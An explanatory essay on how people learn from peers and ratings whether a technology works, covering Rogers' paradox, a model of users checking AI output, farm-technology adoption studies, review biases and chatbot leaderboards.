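Copying saves effort only if someone else makes the effort. In 1988, the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying can spread through a group because it benefits each new copier, yet leave the group no better off. This result is known as Rogers' paradox.

Suppose the right assistant saves a programmer ten hours a month and the wrong one saves nothing. Testing takes four hours a month and always identifies the right one, so a tester gains six hours. A copier spends no time testing and uses whatever a random colleague used last month. Each month, updates have a 20% chance of making last month's right choice wrong.

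The first copier's colleagues are all testers, so she has the right assistant 80% of the time and gains eight hours. Others notice and start copying too. Copiers then often copy other copiers, whose choices may be several updates out of date. When about 63% of the group are copiers, the copiers have the right assistant only 60% of the time and gain six hours, the same as testers. Nobody then has a reason to switch, and the average gain is six hours, which is what it would be if nobody copied.

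In the tournament, strategies that learned almost entirely by copying beat the others. But a population made up only of such players tended to earn less than populations using lower-ranked strategies, because they depended on other players to discover good actions. When a population only copied, and did so without errors, no new actions entered it and earnings stayed low.

Copying does not always cause this loss. Among the finalist strategies, populations that copied more had slightly higher average payoffs, while among poor strategies they had much lower ones. Rendell and colleagues found that successful strategies learned mostly when payoffs had just dropped, and otherwise kept using what they had learned. For a programmer, this would mean testing an assistant again when its work gets noticeably worse. That rule works well for ordinary faults but would miss a rare failure, which causes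 no noticeable drop in quality.

Checking AI output creates the same temptation to leave the work to others. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models checking as a repeated game between users and developers, and treats trust as a decision to check less often. Developers make either safe or unsafe AI. Some users always use it without checking, some never use it, and some check every time and stop using it if they find it unsafe. Others adjust how often they check, for example by checking only a quarter of the time after three safe results in a row. Over time, users and developers tend to copy whoever in their own group is earning more.

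In the main example, a user gains 4 points a round from safe AI, minus any points spent on checks. While every developer is safe, users who never check earn the most, so others copy them. A safe developer earns 3.5 points a round. An unsafe one spends less on safety and earns 3.9 from a user who never checks, even after a small fine. But a user who always checks leaves after the first of ten rounds, so the unsafe developer averages only 0.39 points a round from that user.

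If users either always check or never do, these figures imply that being unsafe becomes advantageous once more than about 89% of them never check. Below that level, the users who check protect everyone else. But each of them would do better by not checking, so when users copy their more successful peers, fewer of them check and the protection weakens.

In the simulation, developers stay safe when a check costs little. When it costs 0.5 points, behavior cycles as users stop checking, developers become unsafe, and users become careful again. When it costs 1 point, a quarter of what safe AI is worth, developers become unsafe and most users give up on AI.

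Users give up in these simulations because unsafe AI does them more harm than good. If unsafe AI is still useful on balance, and the fine is smaller than the cost of making it safe, the model has another stable outcome, in which everyone uses unsafe AI and nobody checks it. This outcome best fits rare failures, since an assistant that fails once in 1,000 uses may well be worth using.

Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learned from their own experience, by trial and error, instead of copying. Safe AI then persisted at higher checking costs, mainly because users kept experimenting, so some were always checking. When users experimented 10% of the time, 56% of developers stayed safe at a checking cost of 2 points. But users who learned faster also gave up checking faster, and every developer then became unsafe at a cost of 1.5 points.

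The model overstates how well checking works, because it assumes that one check always reveals whether the AI is unsafe. If an assistant fails once in 1,000 uses, a user who checks all ten outputs has only about a 1% chance of finding a failure, so an unsafe developer would lose almost nothing from users' checks. In the model, unsafe developers also pay the fine when no user checks, which assumes that some authority already knows what they are doing. The case for easy checks and serious penalties is still sound, but detecting rare failures would require pooling results from many uses.

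### What the number of users can show

A rare failure reduces the number of people using a tool only if the people it harms notice and leave, and fewer new users join than leave. Suppose 1,000 programmers each use an assistant 500 times, it fails once per 1,000 uses on average, and they notice one failure in ten. About 49 of them will notice at least one failure. If a fifth of those 49 stop using the assistant, it loses about ten users.

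Suppose another 50 or so leave in the same period because they change jobs or dislike the price. That number could easily be seven higher or lower by chance, so ten extra departures would not stand out. If 100 new programmers join, the total still rises by 40.

A failure that harms only some users can be even harder to see. If the assistant harms 20 of the 1,000 users, half of them notice, and half of those who notice leave, the assistant loses only five users. The number of users would barely change even if all 20 were severely harmed.

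With a million users, chance matters much less. The intermittent failure would cause about 10,000 people to leave, while chance would typically change the number of ordinary departures by only about 220. A company that knew its normal rate of departures could see the increase, but it could not tell from the count whether the cause was deleted files, a higher price or a better rival. Outsiders rarely have such detailed figures.

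Many people keep using an AI tool after noticing it fail, like the student who used AI at 2 a.m. despite thinking it terrible at math. Others stop using a tool only for the task it does badly, and neither group would change a count of users.

When people stop using an AI tool, their decision is more informative if they have something in common. Suppose five members of a patient group for kidney disease stop asking a chatbot about painkillers. If the other members know that all five have stopped, they have good reason to ask why, even though the chatbot's total number of users may not change.

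## Learning from peers as a new technology spreads

Suppose five programmers in the same office start using the same coding assistant within a month. They may have learned from each other that it works. Or they may have had the same deadline or read the same article, and would each have started using it even if they had never spoken. Economists have studied how to tell these explanations apart mostly among farmers, because researchers can see what farmers plant, measure what they harvest and ask whose advice they take.

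### Telling learning from resemblance

Olken (2008), in *Technology Lecture 1*, a set of slides for a course at MIT, writes the problem as an equation. With simpler symbols, it is:

y = α + βG + u + ε

Here y is what one farmer does, such as how much fertiliser he uses, and G is what the farmers around him do. The researcher wants to find β, the influence of those other farmers. α is a constant, ε covers factors specific to this farmer, and u is anything the researcher cannot observe that affects the whole group at once, such as good rain. If good rain leads everyone in a village to use more fertiliser, each farmer will resemble his neighbours, and β will look large even if no farmer has learned from another.

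Olken gives three ways around this. Researchers can follow farmers over time and test whether their neighbours' past experience predicts what they do next. They can compare the people a farmer talks to with those who merely farm nearby. Or they can give the technology to some people at random and watch what their acquaintances do.

CSISA (2014), a research programme on South Asian farming, describes a randomised experiment in India. Farmers bid at auction for laser land levelling, which flattens fields so that they need less water, and a lottery then decided which of the winning bidders got it. All the winning bidders had wanted levelling, so the friends of those who got it should have been similar to the friends of those who did not. If the first group of friends then wanted levelling more than the second, the tendency of people to have friends like themselves could not explain the difference.

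### Own and neighbours' experience with new seeds

In the late 1960s, Indian farmers began planting new high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice, a change known as the Green Revolution. The seeds could produce much larger harvests, but only with the right amount of fertiliser, which farmers had to discover. *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others* (Foster and Rosenzweig, 1995) used data on a representative sample of rural households and found that a farmer's own experience and that of neighbours both made the new seeds more profitable.

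In their model, which Olken's slides set out, profit falls with the square of the gap between the amount of fertiliser a farmer uses and the best amount. The best amount varies from plot to plot around an average, which the farmer is trying to learn. The variance of the farmer's belief about that average is 1/(a + bS + cN), where a is what the farmer knew at the start, S is the farmer's own experience with the seeds, N is the average experience of the neighbours, and b and c are the weights on each kind of experience. A neighbour's trial counts for less than the farmer's own because the farmer sees it less clearly. If the poorer view adds three times as much variance as the differences between plots, the farmer learns as much from one trial by each of four neighbours as from one of their own.

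Olken reports that, in Foster and Rosenzweig's estimates, farmers' own experience mattered much more than their neighbours'. Both became less valuable over time at a similar rate, as the model predicts, because another trial adds little once a farmer knows roughly how much fertiliser to use.

Foster and Rosenzweig also checked for false signs of learning. Neighbours' experience with the new seeds should not help farmers who still grow the old ones. When they compared different farmers, that experience appeared to help, perhaps because villages with good land had both more new seeds and higher profits. The apparent effect disappeared when they tracked changes within the same households.

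Rosenzweig (2010), in *Microeconomic Approaches to Development*, reviews this work and adds that farmers whose neighbours had a lot of land, and so were likely to try the seeds early, were less likely to adopt them at first. They could wait and learn from their neighbours' results without testing the seeds themselves. Copiers face the same temptation when others do the testing, but the delay is also evidence of learning, because farmers who simply imitated their neighbours would have adopted sooner. In simulations of the model, learning from neighbours raised profits on balance but slowed adoption.

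### Pineapple growers and surprising harvests

In the 1990s, many farmers in southern Ghana switched from maize and cassava to pineapples for export, and they disagreed about how much fertiliser the new crop needed. Conley and Udry (2008), in *Learning About a New Technology*, followed farmers in three villages for two years. They asked each farmer about seven others, chosen at random, and counted two farmers as linked if either had ever asked the other for advice. The median farmer had two of these links.

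Conley and Udry compared the profit from each harvest with the median profit on nearby plots where farmers had used a similar amount of fertiliser at about the same time. They counted a higher profit as good news about that amount of fertiliser and a lower one as bad news. Nearby plots had much the same rain, weeds and pests, so these could not easily explain a difference in profit. They then looked at 107 times when one of 47 farmers planted again and could change how much fertiliser he used.

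Farmers typically had a 13% chance of switching between using fertiliser and using none. When a farmer's contacts had more bad results with the same choice he had made (an increase of one standard deviation), his chance of switching rose to about 72%. An equal increase in bad results with the alternative lowered it to about 5%. Good news had no clear effect on whether farmers switched, but it did affect the size and direction of changes in their fertiliser use, since they adjusted towards amounts that had done surprisingly well for others.

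Only farmers who had recently taken up pineapples clearly responded to good news, mainly when it came from experienced growers. Conley and Udry could also compare the effects of a farmer's own good results and other people's for 19 farmers, and found no significant difference. Foster and Rosenzweig found that a farmer's own experience had a much larger effect than his neighbours' experience, but they had to treat the whole village as his source of information, and many of those neighbours may never have discussed seeds with him.

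Conley and Udry tested their method on maize and cassava, which these villages had grown together for decades, so farmers had little left to learn. As expected, farmers did not adjust their labour in response to their contacts' results. But when the researchers used physical neighbours instead of contacts, farmers seemed to learn a great deal. A typical increase in good news from neighbours went with a rise in labour equal to a third of the average, but this was entirely due to shared growing conditions. A study that treats everyone in an office as peers, and finds that they adopt AI tools together, could also mistake the effect of shared conditions for learning.

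Learning from neighbours sometimes misled farmers. About a quarter of them used more fertiliser after others did well with a lot of it, and their profits grew by an average of 122 cedis per plant. About as many used less after others did well with little, and their profits grew by only 62 cedis. Conley and Udry think cutting back was a mistake, mainly because almost all growers were using fertiliser when the two researchers returned some years later. A neighbour who does well without fertiliser may just have been lucky, and so may a colleague who stops checking AI-written code and has no trouble for a month.

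News also spread only a short way, because these villagers thought it improper to gossip about another farmer's affairs. A farmer's own contacts might know about his bad harvest, but their contacts might not. Olken describes a similar limit in Kenya, where Duflo, Kremer and Robinson had farmers test fertiliser on a demonstration plot. Those farmers were 10 to 17 percentage points more likely to use it later. The effect was about as large among acquaintances whom the researchers invited to discuss the results, though it faded faster. Other neighbours did not respond at all. Only 46% of farmers could say what their neighbours had planted.

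### Rice, wheat and hidden differences between farms

Even neighbours who talk freely can be poor guides if the same seeds do well on one farm and badly on the next. Munshi (2004) tested this in *Social learning in a heterogeneous population* by comparing wheat and rice during the Green Revolution. The new rice seeds were more sensitive to growing conditions than the new wheat seeds, and conditions varied more in the rice-growing regions. Farmers could not observe some of the differences that mattered, so a rice grower who saw a neighbour's crop fail could not tell whether the seeds were bad or just unsuited to that neighbour's land.

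A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose luck makes a farm's yield vary by about 300 kilograms per hectare from season to season, for either crop. Suppose also that hidden differences between farms make average yields vary by about 100 kilograms for wheat and 300 for rice. A farmer who has never planted the new seeds averages one season's yields from N neighbours to predict the average yield on their own land. If s² is the variance due to luck and v² is the variance between farms, the variance of the prediction error is:

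v² + (v² + s²)/N

Learning from more neighbours improves a farmer's estimate of the local average, but even a perfect estimate doesn't tell the farmer how their own land differs from it.

| Evidence | Typical error, wheat | Typical error, rice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 neighbours, one season each | 141 kg | 329 kg |
| 1,000 neighbours, one season each | 100 kg | 300 kg |
| One season on own land | 300 kg | 300 kg |
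| Nine seasons on own land | 100 kg | 100 kg |

Rice growers learn as much from one season on their own farm as from 1,000 neighbours, but wheat growers need about nine seasons to learn that much. Wheat growers therefore have good reason to follow their neighbours, while rice growers should rely mostly on their own trials.

Munshi found that wheat growers responded strongly to their neighbours' experience, but rice growers did not. Rice growers also appeared to experiment more on their own land, which would have made up for what they could not learn from others.

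The closest field evidence on how people treat peers' experience of a tool that works for some users and not for others comes from rice growers, and it is fairly encouraging. They did not treat their neighbours' success with seeds as proof that the same seeds would work for them. But they had advantages that users of AI tools often lack. Farmers know that land varies, and they can see a poor harvest. Someone with kidney disease may not know that it affects which painkillers are safe, and so may have no reason to discount healthy colleagues' good experiences with an AI tool.

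Experimenting is also less risky for a farmer, who can plant a new variety on a small plot and lose little if it fails. A programmer can do something similar by trying a coding assistant on a copy of her files, but a patient can't test advice about painkillers as safely.

In *Learning from Others in Heterogeneous Environments*, Tjernström (2017) points out a weakness in Munshi's comparison of rice and wheat. Besides being less sensitive to local conditions than rice, the new wheat varieties had much higher returns than the traditional ones, and fairly certain yields. Wheat growers may therefore have responded to their neighbours because the news was better, not because it was more relevant to their own land.

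Tjernström avoided this problem by studying a single crop. In western Kenya, researchers gave randomly chosen farmers 250 grams each of a new hybrid maize seed, enough to plant about a thirtieth of an average farm. Almost all planted it. Tjernström then asked how much they had harvested and how much they would have expected from their usual seed. In 20 villages, 575 farmers, just over half of whom had received seed, also named the people they knew and talked to, so she could calculate the average result among each farmer's contacts.

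Among farmers without the seed, these results affected how familiar they were with it and how much they would pay for it, even after accounting for how many of their contacts had tried it. Tjernström argues that this is evidence of learning. Someone who only imitates others would respond to how many people use a seed, but not to how well it has done for them. Contacts had a weaker effect in villages where soil quality varied more. This supports Munshi's conclusion without comparing two crops.

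Handing out seed in the experiment may itself have changed who talked to whom. Tjernström recorded farmers' contacts more than a year afterward, and farmers who had received the seed knew more of the other recipients. She tried leaving out contacts with whom farmers had first discussed maize after the seed arrived, but this removed only about one in 20 contacts.

Her explanation also differs from Munshi's because it doesn't require hidden conditions. Even if all farmers know exactly what soil everyone has, a farmer's most similar neighbour will have less similar soil in a varied village than in a uniform one. Similarly, a programmer who works in a rare language may know that this makes her experience unusual, but have no colleague from whose experience she could learn much.

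People may also misjudge which similarities matter. The pineapple growers Conley and Udry studied responded more to news from farmers of similar wealth, but the study found no significant evidence that they gave more weight to farmers with the same soil type. The sample was small, and wealth may have mattered for reasons the researchers did not measure.

Kenya's maize also shows that a popular product can be a poor fit for many of its users. Tjernström cites a national survey from 2010 in which more than two thirds of the farmers using hybrid seed planted a variety developed in 1986. The hybrids of that period suited the Kenyan highlands but did not suit many other parts of the country. Farmers may not have chosen the variety because it was popular, since a single company sold all of Kenya's hybrid maize in the mid-1980s. But a farmer outside the highlands who took its popularity as evidence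 that it suited their land would often have been wrong.

### When other people's experience slows adoption

Learning from peers can hold a technology back. In *Learning About New Technologies Through Social Networks* (2015), Grant Miller and Ahmed Mobarak examined how demand for cookstoves in rural Bangladesh depended on what people learned through opinion leaders and acquaintances. The stoves were meant to produce less smoke or use less fuel than traditional ones. Some households learned whether respected local people had chosen a stove, while others could hear about the stoves from people they knew.

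An earlier version of the paper, *Learning about new technologies through opinion leaders and social networks*, reports that both kinds of information mattered more for stoves whose benefits were less evident. Households generally drew negative conclusions from what they learned. This may be because sellers already advertise a product's benefits, so people turn to acquaintances mainly to learn about its faults.

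Slower adoption was not necessarily a mistake, because a healthier stove does little for a household that finds it awkward to cook on and stops using it. But people can pass on only what they notice. A cook soon learns whether a stove takes longer to boil rice, while any benefit to her lungs may take years to appear and be hard to trace to the stove. Similarly, people may complain about an AI tool's slow answers or irritating tone without mentioning its most harmful errors.

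### Pressure to use a tool

People also adopt technology because someone expects them to. In 2003, Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues combined eight earlier models of why people accept new technology into one, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology. In this model, people's intention to use a system depends on how useful and how easy to use they expect it to be, and on social influence. Whether they use it then depends on that intention and on practical support, such as training. Age, gender, experience and whether use is voluntary change how much these factors matter.

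Venkatesh and colleagues tested the model on 215 employees in four organisations that were introducing new software, two of which made its use compulsory. The researchers surveyed employees after training, a month later and three months later, and recorded their actual use. Social influence affected employees' intentions to use the software only where use was compulsory, and this effect faded as they gained experience.

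This resembles the result for pineapple growers, among whom only newcomers responded clearly to others' good results, but the kind of influence was different. Employees reported on the questionnaire whether people important to them thought they should use the system and whether management supported it, but not what had happened to colleagues who used it. Unlike a farmer who learns something about fertiliser from a neighbour's failed crop, an employee learns very little about a chatbot's errors from hearing that the boss wants everyone to use it.

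The model also doesn't show that experienced users are right to pay less attention to others. They may know how fast an assistant is and which tasks it does best, but still need others to tell them about its rare failures.

Many later studies of technology acceptance measured only what people said they intended to do, which is weaker evidence than usage records. A person who answers questions about her colleagues' approval and her own intentions in the same survey may give matching answers to be consistent. She may also assume that colleagues approve of a tool because she already wants to use it. And people often don't do what they intend. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour by only 0.36.

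### Peers and AI tools

Workers are much more likely to use AI if their employers encourage it. In 2025, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard published surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations. Where employers encouraged the use of chatbots, 83% of workers had used them, compared with 47% where employers did not. But employers may encourage chatbots because the tools suit the work or because staff are already keen to use them, so part of the gap may reflect differences between workplaces.

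A company could separate these explanations by giving an AI tool to randomly chosen employees and checking its records to see whether their colleagues then start using the tool too. More importantly, it could use Tjernström's test to find out whether colleagues respond to how many people use the tool or to how well it has worked for them. If Munshi's result holds for AI tools, the effect should be weaker in teams whose members do very different work.

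*It would work for me too* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is an early interview study of what developers want to learn from each other about AI coding tools. The researchers interviewed 17 developers about how online communities affected their trust in these tools, then showed 11 developers mock-ups of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that included other users' ratings and experiences. They did the interviews in the summer of 2022, when AI coding tools mostly completed short pieces of code, and recruited people who already followed online discussions about them. The findings are therefore better evidence of how people use others' experiences than of how much those experiences influence developers in general.

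The developers wanted to see the tool used on real projects, including when it failed. They distrusted isolated successes, and one said that a single screenshot of a clever suggestion would not prove that Copilot was good overall. They also looked for accounts relevant to their own work. One developer ignored bad reviews of functions he did not plan to use, but usually did not try a tool if the functions he needed had bad reviews. Another learned from other users that Kite, an assistant that has since shut down, did poorly in some programming languages, and decided to use it for only one language.

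Like Munshi's rice growers, these developers wanted to know whether someone else's result applied to them. This was easier for them to judge than for the rice growers, because a post can state the language, the task and the request. But posts often left out the settings or surrounding code that had affected the result. Good accounts also took effort to produce. One developer stayed up until seven in the morning preparing a video about a single project, and another worried more about how his writing looked in public than among friends.

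Other people's accounts also changed what developers expected. One developer had read that Tabnine, another assistant, wrote 20 to 30 percent of the code in a file. When he found that it mostly just finished lines, he stopped using it. Another had watched a video that showed Kite both succeeding and failing, so he was not disappointed when it did less than he had first imagined. Describing a tool's failures can warn people when to be careful and also help keep them from giving up on it after a few bad results.

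Reading about a security breach caused by code from Copilot led one developer to spend more time verifying its output. Others learned from online discussions that Copilot had suggested private keys belonging to other people, a problem they might never have encountered in their own work.

The developers usually wanted to try a tool themselves before deciding how far to trust it. Several tried to reproduce what others had posted, including failures. But some dismissed accounts they could not confirm, and one called them "misinformation", even though a fault that is rare or depends on someone else's code will seldom recur on a single try.

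## Ratings and reputation systems

A count of users includes people who dislike a tool as well as people who like it. A reputation system separates them. It collects ratings from people who have used a product or dealt with a seller, and publishes the results, usually as an average number of stars or a percentage of positive ratings. Because people give ratings after use, the ratings can reflect the outcomes they experienced.

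Ratings influence people's choices. In *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011), the economist Michael Luca compared restaurants' ratings on the review site Yelp with their revenue in Washington State's records. Yelp rounded each average to the nearest half star, so a restaurant averaging 3.76 displayed four stars and one averaging 3.74 displayed three and a half. Restaurants with such close averages are about equally good, so any consistent difference in their revenue comes from the displayed rating. Luca estimated that an extra star raised revenue by 5% to 9%. Only independent restaurants showed this effect, perhaps because diners already knew what to expect from chains.

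Because this method compares restaurants of similar quality, it shows that people follow ratings, not that ratings are accurate. Better evidence of accuracy comes from the auction site eBay. In a 2010 study of eBay sellers' histories, Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found that sellers' weekly sales were growing by 5% before their first negative rating and shrinking by 8% after it. Sellers also received more negative ratings than usual just before they left the site. This suggests that the ratings reflected a real decline in how sellers treated buyers, although bad ratings may also have caused some of them to leave.

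Economists who modelled how eBay buyers decide whether to leave a rating estimated that 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time, despite biases in the ratings. This suggests that ratings can reveal common faults, but 25 transactions are far too few to reveal a rare failure.

### Who leaves a rating

Most reputation systems depend on voluntary ratings. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2008) estimated how satisfied eBay traders were when they left no rating. At the time, buyers and sellers rated each other, and each could see the other's rating as soon as it appeared, so a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return. The researchers based their estimates on how often each combination of positive, neutral, negative and missing ratings occurred, and on who had rated first.

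*Estimating trading risks through online feedback* (2008), from the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, draws on 51,062 auctions of rare coins. It estimates that 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% were neutral or mildly dissatisfied, and 0.7% were very dissatisfied. Yet 99% of the feedback on eBay was positive. Most of the unreported complaints seem to have been mild, since the share of very dissatisfied buyers was close to the 1% of ratings that were not positive.

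Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis proposed a simpler correction in 2015. They divided a seller's positive ratings by the seller's total sales instead of by the number of ratings received. If two sellers each make 100 sales and get no negative ratings, but one gets 80 positive ratings and the other gets 50, eBay's usual score is 100% for both. Their corrected scores are 80% and 50%. The median seller on eBay had a usual score of 100%, but the average corrected score was about 64%. In an experiment, buyers were more likely to return to eBay when its search results favoured sellers with high corrected scores.

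Correcting for buyers who leave no rating requires the number of sales, which a platform has but the public may not. Similarly, a chatbot company knows how many answers got no rating, but someone who sees only the number of thumbs up and thumbs down cannot make the correction.

*De-Biasing the Reporting Bias in Social Media Analytics* estimates how likely customers on Blockbuster's film website were to review a film, depending on their opinion of it. The probability was 32% for satisfied customers, 23% for indifferent ones and 6% for unsatisfied ones. Suppose a film satisfies 60 of every 100 customers, leaves 20 indifferent and disappoints 20. At these rates, they would write about 25 reviews, with about 19 from satisfied customers and one from a disappointed customer. The disappointed 20% of the audience would therefore write only about 5% of the reviews.

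People also mostly buy things they expect to like. One experiment removed the choice of whether to buy and whether to review by having every participant review the same music CD, *Mr. A-Z*. Only 3% gave it five stars and 7% gave it one, with most ratings in between. On Amazon, the same CD had a much higher average, with mostly five-star ratings, some one-star ratings and few in the middle. The researchers concluded that people who expected to dislike the CD had not bought it, and that buyers with moderate opinions had not bothered to review it.

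The Amazon pattern differs from the Blockbuster pattern because very unhappy customers do seem to write reviews on Amazon, so there is no universal reporting rate for correcting an AI tool's ratings. Ratings also depend on who chooses to use the tool. If programmers who work in rare languages expect a coding assistant to be useless and never install it, its average rating will come mostly from people it suits. That rating is fine for programmers like those who rated it, but misleading for someone who works in a rare language and reads it as a forecast.

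### Inflated and bought ratings

Ratings can also become less informative over time. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied an online labour market where employers hire people for tasks such as programming and data entry. The share of contracts that ended with a perfect five-star rating for the worker rose from 33% to 85% in six years.

Ratings might have risen because workers got better, so Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with the written comments. They fitted a statistical model that predicted stars from the wording of early comments, then applied it to later ones. The comments had become more positive, but by much less than the star ratings had risen. More than half of the rise in scores was inflation. Employers who called a worker's results "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

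The platform had also begun asking employers for a private rating that neither the worker nor future employers could see. Of the employers who privately said they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave at least four stars. Employers almost never praised a worker privately and criticized them publicly. Filippas and colleagues argue that employers avoid giving bad public ratings because the worker may complain, or because they don't want to harm the worker's prospects. Once most workers have five stars, a four-star rating does more damage, so employers become reluctant to give that too.

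After ten months, the platform started publishing averages of the private ratings in batches, so workers usually could not tell which employer had given which rating. Those ratings immediately began to rise, while the written comments changed little. This anonymity gave employers little reason to fear revenge, so sympathy probably explains much of the rise.

Filippas and colleagues' model predicts less inflation where raters bear little of the harm a bad rating causes, and they suggest this is why ratings of products on Amazon are more spread out. Ratings of major AI tools may therefore inflate more slowly than those of a small plug-in whose developer replies to users by name, because few people feel bad about giving a large company's chatbot a low rating. In either case, readers can learn more from the comments than from the stars, because the word "terrible" remained a warning even when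 employers gave higher ratings alongside it.

Sellers can also pay for good reviews. Research assistants for *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio) joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited customers to buy a product and praise it in return for compensation. Over nine months they found about 1,500 products promoted this way. After recruitment began, a product's average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and its number of new reviews nearly doubled.

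Sales rose too, from about 16 units a week to 20, but many sellers had cut prices or advertised more at the same time. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a purge in March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Some sellers happened to buy reviews just before or during the purge and so got little benefit from them. Comparing their products with the others, He and colleagues estimated that fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16%.

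Within eight weeks of the last post recruiting fake reviewers, products' average ratings fell from 4.4 to 4.1, and the share of one-star reviews rose substantially. Apparently most of these products were poor and buyers discovered this. That suggests fake reviews do harm, although some economists had suggested they might not, because sellers of good products would have the most to gain from getting noticed.

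This correction depended on buyers noticing what was wrong. If a company bought reviews for a coding assistant that deletes files once in 1,000 uses, few new users would have a reason to complain in the first eight weeks. Honest reviews might never bring the rating back down, because most users would be pleased too.

### Sellers who cheat sometimes, or only some buyers

A seller can earn good ratings fairly and then exploit them. *Harvesting Ratings* models companies that temporarily cut their prices. Buyers give better ratings when they think they got good value, so even a company with poor products can build a good reputation this way and benefit from it after the price goes up. An AI company could do something similar by launching a tool that runs on an expensive model and later switching to a cheaper one.

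Sellers can also treat some buyers better than others. Chrysanthos Dellarocas described two forms of this in a 2000 paper on unfair ratings and discriminatory behaviour. In negative discrimination, a seller serves almost everyone well but treats a few buyers badly. In positive discrimination, a seller gives most buyers ordinary service and a few exceptional service, and the ratings from those few raise the average. The table shows how three quite different sellers can have the same score after 100 sales if every buyer leaves an honest rating.

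| Seller | What happens | Positive ratings | Risk for the next buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | One order in 20 goes wrong at random | 95% | About 5% for anyone |
| Alternating | 95 honest sales, then five frauds | 95% | Very high for anyone while the frauds continue |
| Discriminating | Cheats all foreign buyers, who are 5% of customers | 95% | Near certain for foreign buyers, none for others |

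An average rating leaves out the order of the ratings and who gave them. A buyer would need that information to tell a careless seller from one who discriminates between buyers. The careless seller is like an AI tool that fails intermittently, and the discriminating seller is like one that fails selectively.

Protecting a reputation system from dishonest ratings can also remove honest complaints. Suppose 98 people give a chatbot five stars and two people whom it harmed give it one. The average is 4.92, with a standard deviation of 0.56. A filter that removes any rating more than three standard deviations from the average will delete both complaints, which are seven standard deviations below it, and raise the average to 5.0. Two malicious competitors could have submitted the same one-star ratings, so the filter cannot distinguish them from the victims using the ratings alone.

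Computer scientists have studied the same problem in networks of computers that rate each other's reliability. In 2008, Yan Sun, Zhu Han and Ray Liu described what they called a conflicting behaviour attack, in which a malicious computer serves one group well and another badly. Each group reports honestly, but its reports contradict the other group's experience, so each group comes to rate the other as dishonest. The attacker damages the honest computers' trust in each other and may keep a good reputation with half of them.

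An AI tool that performs unevenly across tasks can lead users to distrust one another's reviews, even if nobody intends to mislead them. If a coding assistant is good at Python and bad at an obscure language, both groups of programmers can describe their experience accurately and still dismiss each other's reports. Python programmers may conclude that the assistant's critics are incompetent or exaggerating, and the critics may decide that its admirers never check their code.

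### Proposed remedies

The most common defence against alternating good and bad conduct is to give recent ratings more weight. The labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied displays a worker's score for the last six months more prominently than the lifetime score. Suppose a worker with 490 five-star ratings then receives ten one-star ratings, all for projects of equal value. The lifetime score is still 4.92, but if only 40 of the five-star ratings came from the last six months, the recent score is 4.2, a much clearer warning.

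The same platform weights each rating by the value of the project, so a worker cannot offset a botched $5,000 job with a perfect $20 one. Chatbot ratings are harder to weight by importance because a question about a painkiller costs the user no more than a request for a limerick.

A recent score also hides a seller's earlier frauds after six months of good behaviour. Sun and colleagues therefore proposed that computers should reduce the weight of good behaviour faster than that of bad behaviour as both age, so that a good reputation takes much longer to earn than to lose. But a company that has fixed a fault must then wait a long time for its score to recover, and users may avoid a tool that has become safe.

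To prevent discrimination, Dellarocas proposed hiding the identities of buyers and sellers from each other until they had agreed on a deal, so that sellers couldn't single out particular buyers. This works against deliberate discrimination but not against most selective failures of AI tools. The chatbot that recommended ibuprofen was not singling anyone out, and safe advice would have required more information about the user.

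Dellarocas also proposed clustering similar raters. To estimate how a seller will treat a particular buyer, the system finds people whose ratings of other sellers resemble that buyer's ratings of the same sellers. It then splits their ratings of the seller in question into a high group and a low group, and discards the high group in case those ratings are fraudulent or come from favoured customers. This is deliberately pessimistic, and it can discard good ratings that honest sellers earned.

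People who have given similar ratings in the past can still differ in whatever makes a product fail. Two programmers who agree about five coding tools probably do similar work, but two people who agree about earlier chatbots may differ in kidney health, which can affect whether a chatbot's medical advice is safe for them. A system could group people by medical history instead, but many users would reasonably refuse to provide it.

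Other systems rely first on a user's own record. In 2006, Luke Teacy and colleagues described TRAVOS, a method for software agents that have to choose partners. An agent first uses Beta updating on its own past dealings to estimate how often a partner will perform well. It asks other agents only if it is not confident enough in that estimate, and it gives less weight to agents whose earlier opinions did not match its later experience.

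Giving less weight to people whose experience differs from one's own is sensible for personal advice. Using the same weights in a public score would be a mistake, because it would penalise victims for having unusual experiences.

An agent that relies on its own record can miss rare failures. Suppose it begins with no opinion (a = 1 and b = 1) and stops asking others once it is 95% sure that its estimate of the success rate is within 10 percentage points of the truth. After 20 successes in a row, it estimates a success rate of about 95% and is 96% sure that this is close enough. By then it has stopped asking others, but a failure that happens once in 1,000 uses has had only a 2% chance of appearing. A tolerance of 10 percentage points suits someone choosing between mediocre partners, but it is far too loose for a tool that almost never fails.

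### Leaderboards for AI models

The best-known public ratings of AI models come from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena combines the votes using the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and allows for the strength of its opponents. Leaving ties aside, the chance that model A beats model B is:

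1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' scores. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead wins about 52%.

This design avoids several problems that affect star ratings. Voters who don't know a model's name cannot follow its reputation, and they have no reason to vote kindly to spare someone's feelings. They also judge models they would never have chosen for themselves. But they still choose whether to take part and what to ask, and they usually vote soon after reading an answer, before any delayed harm could appear.

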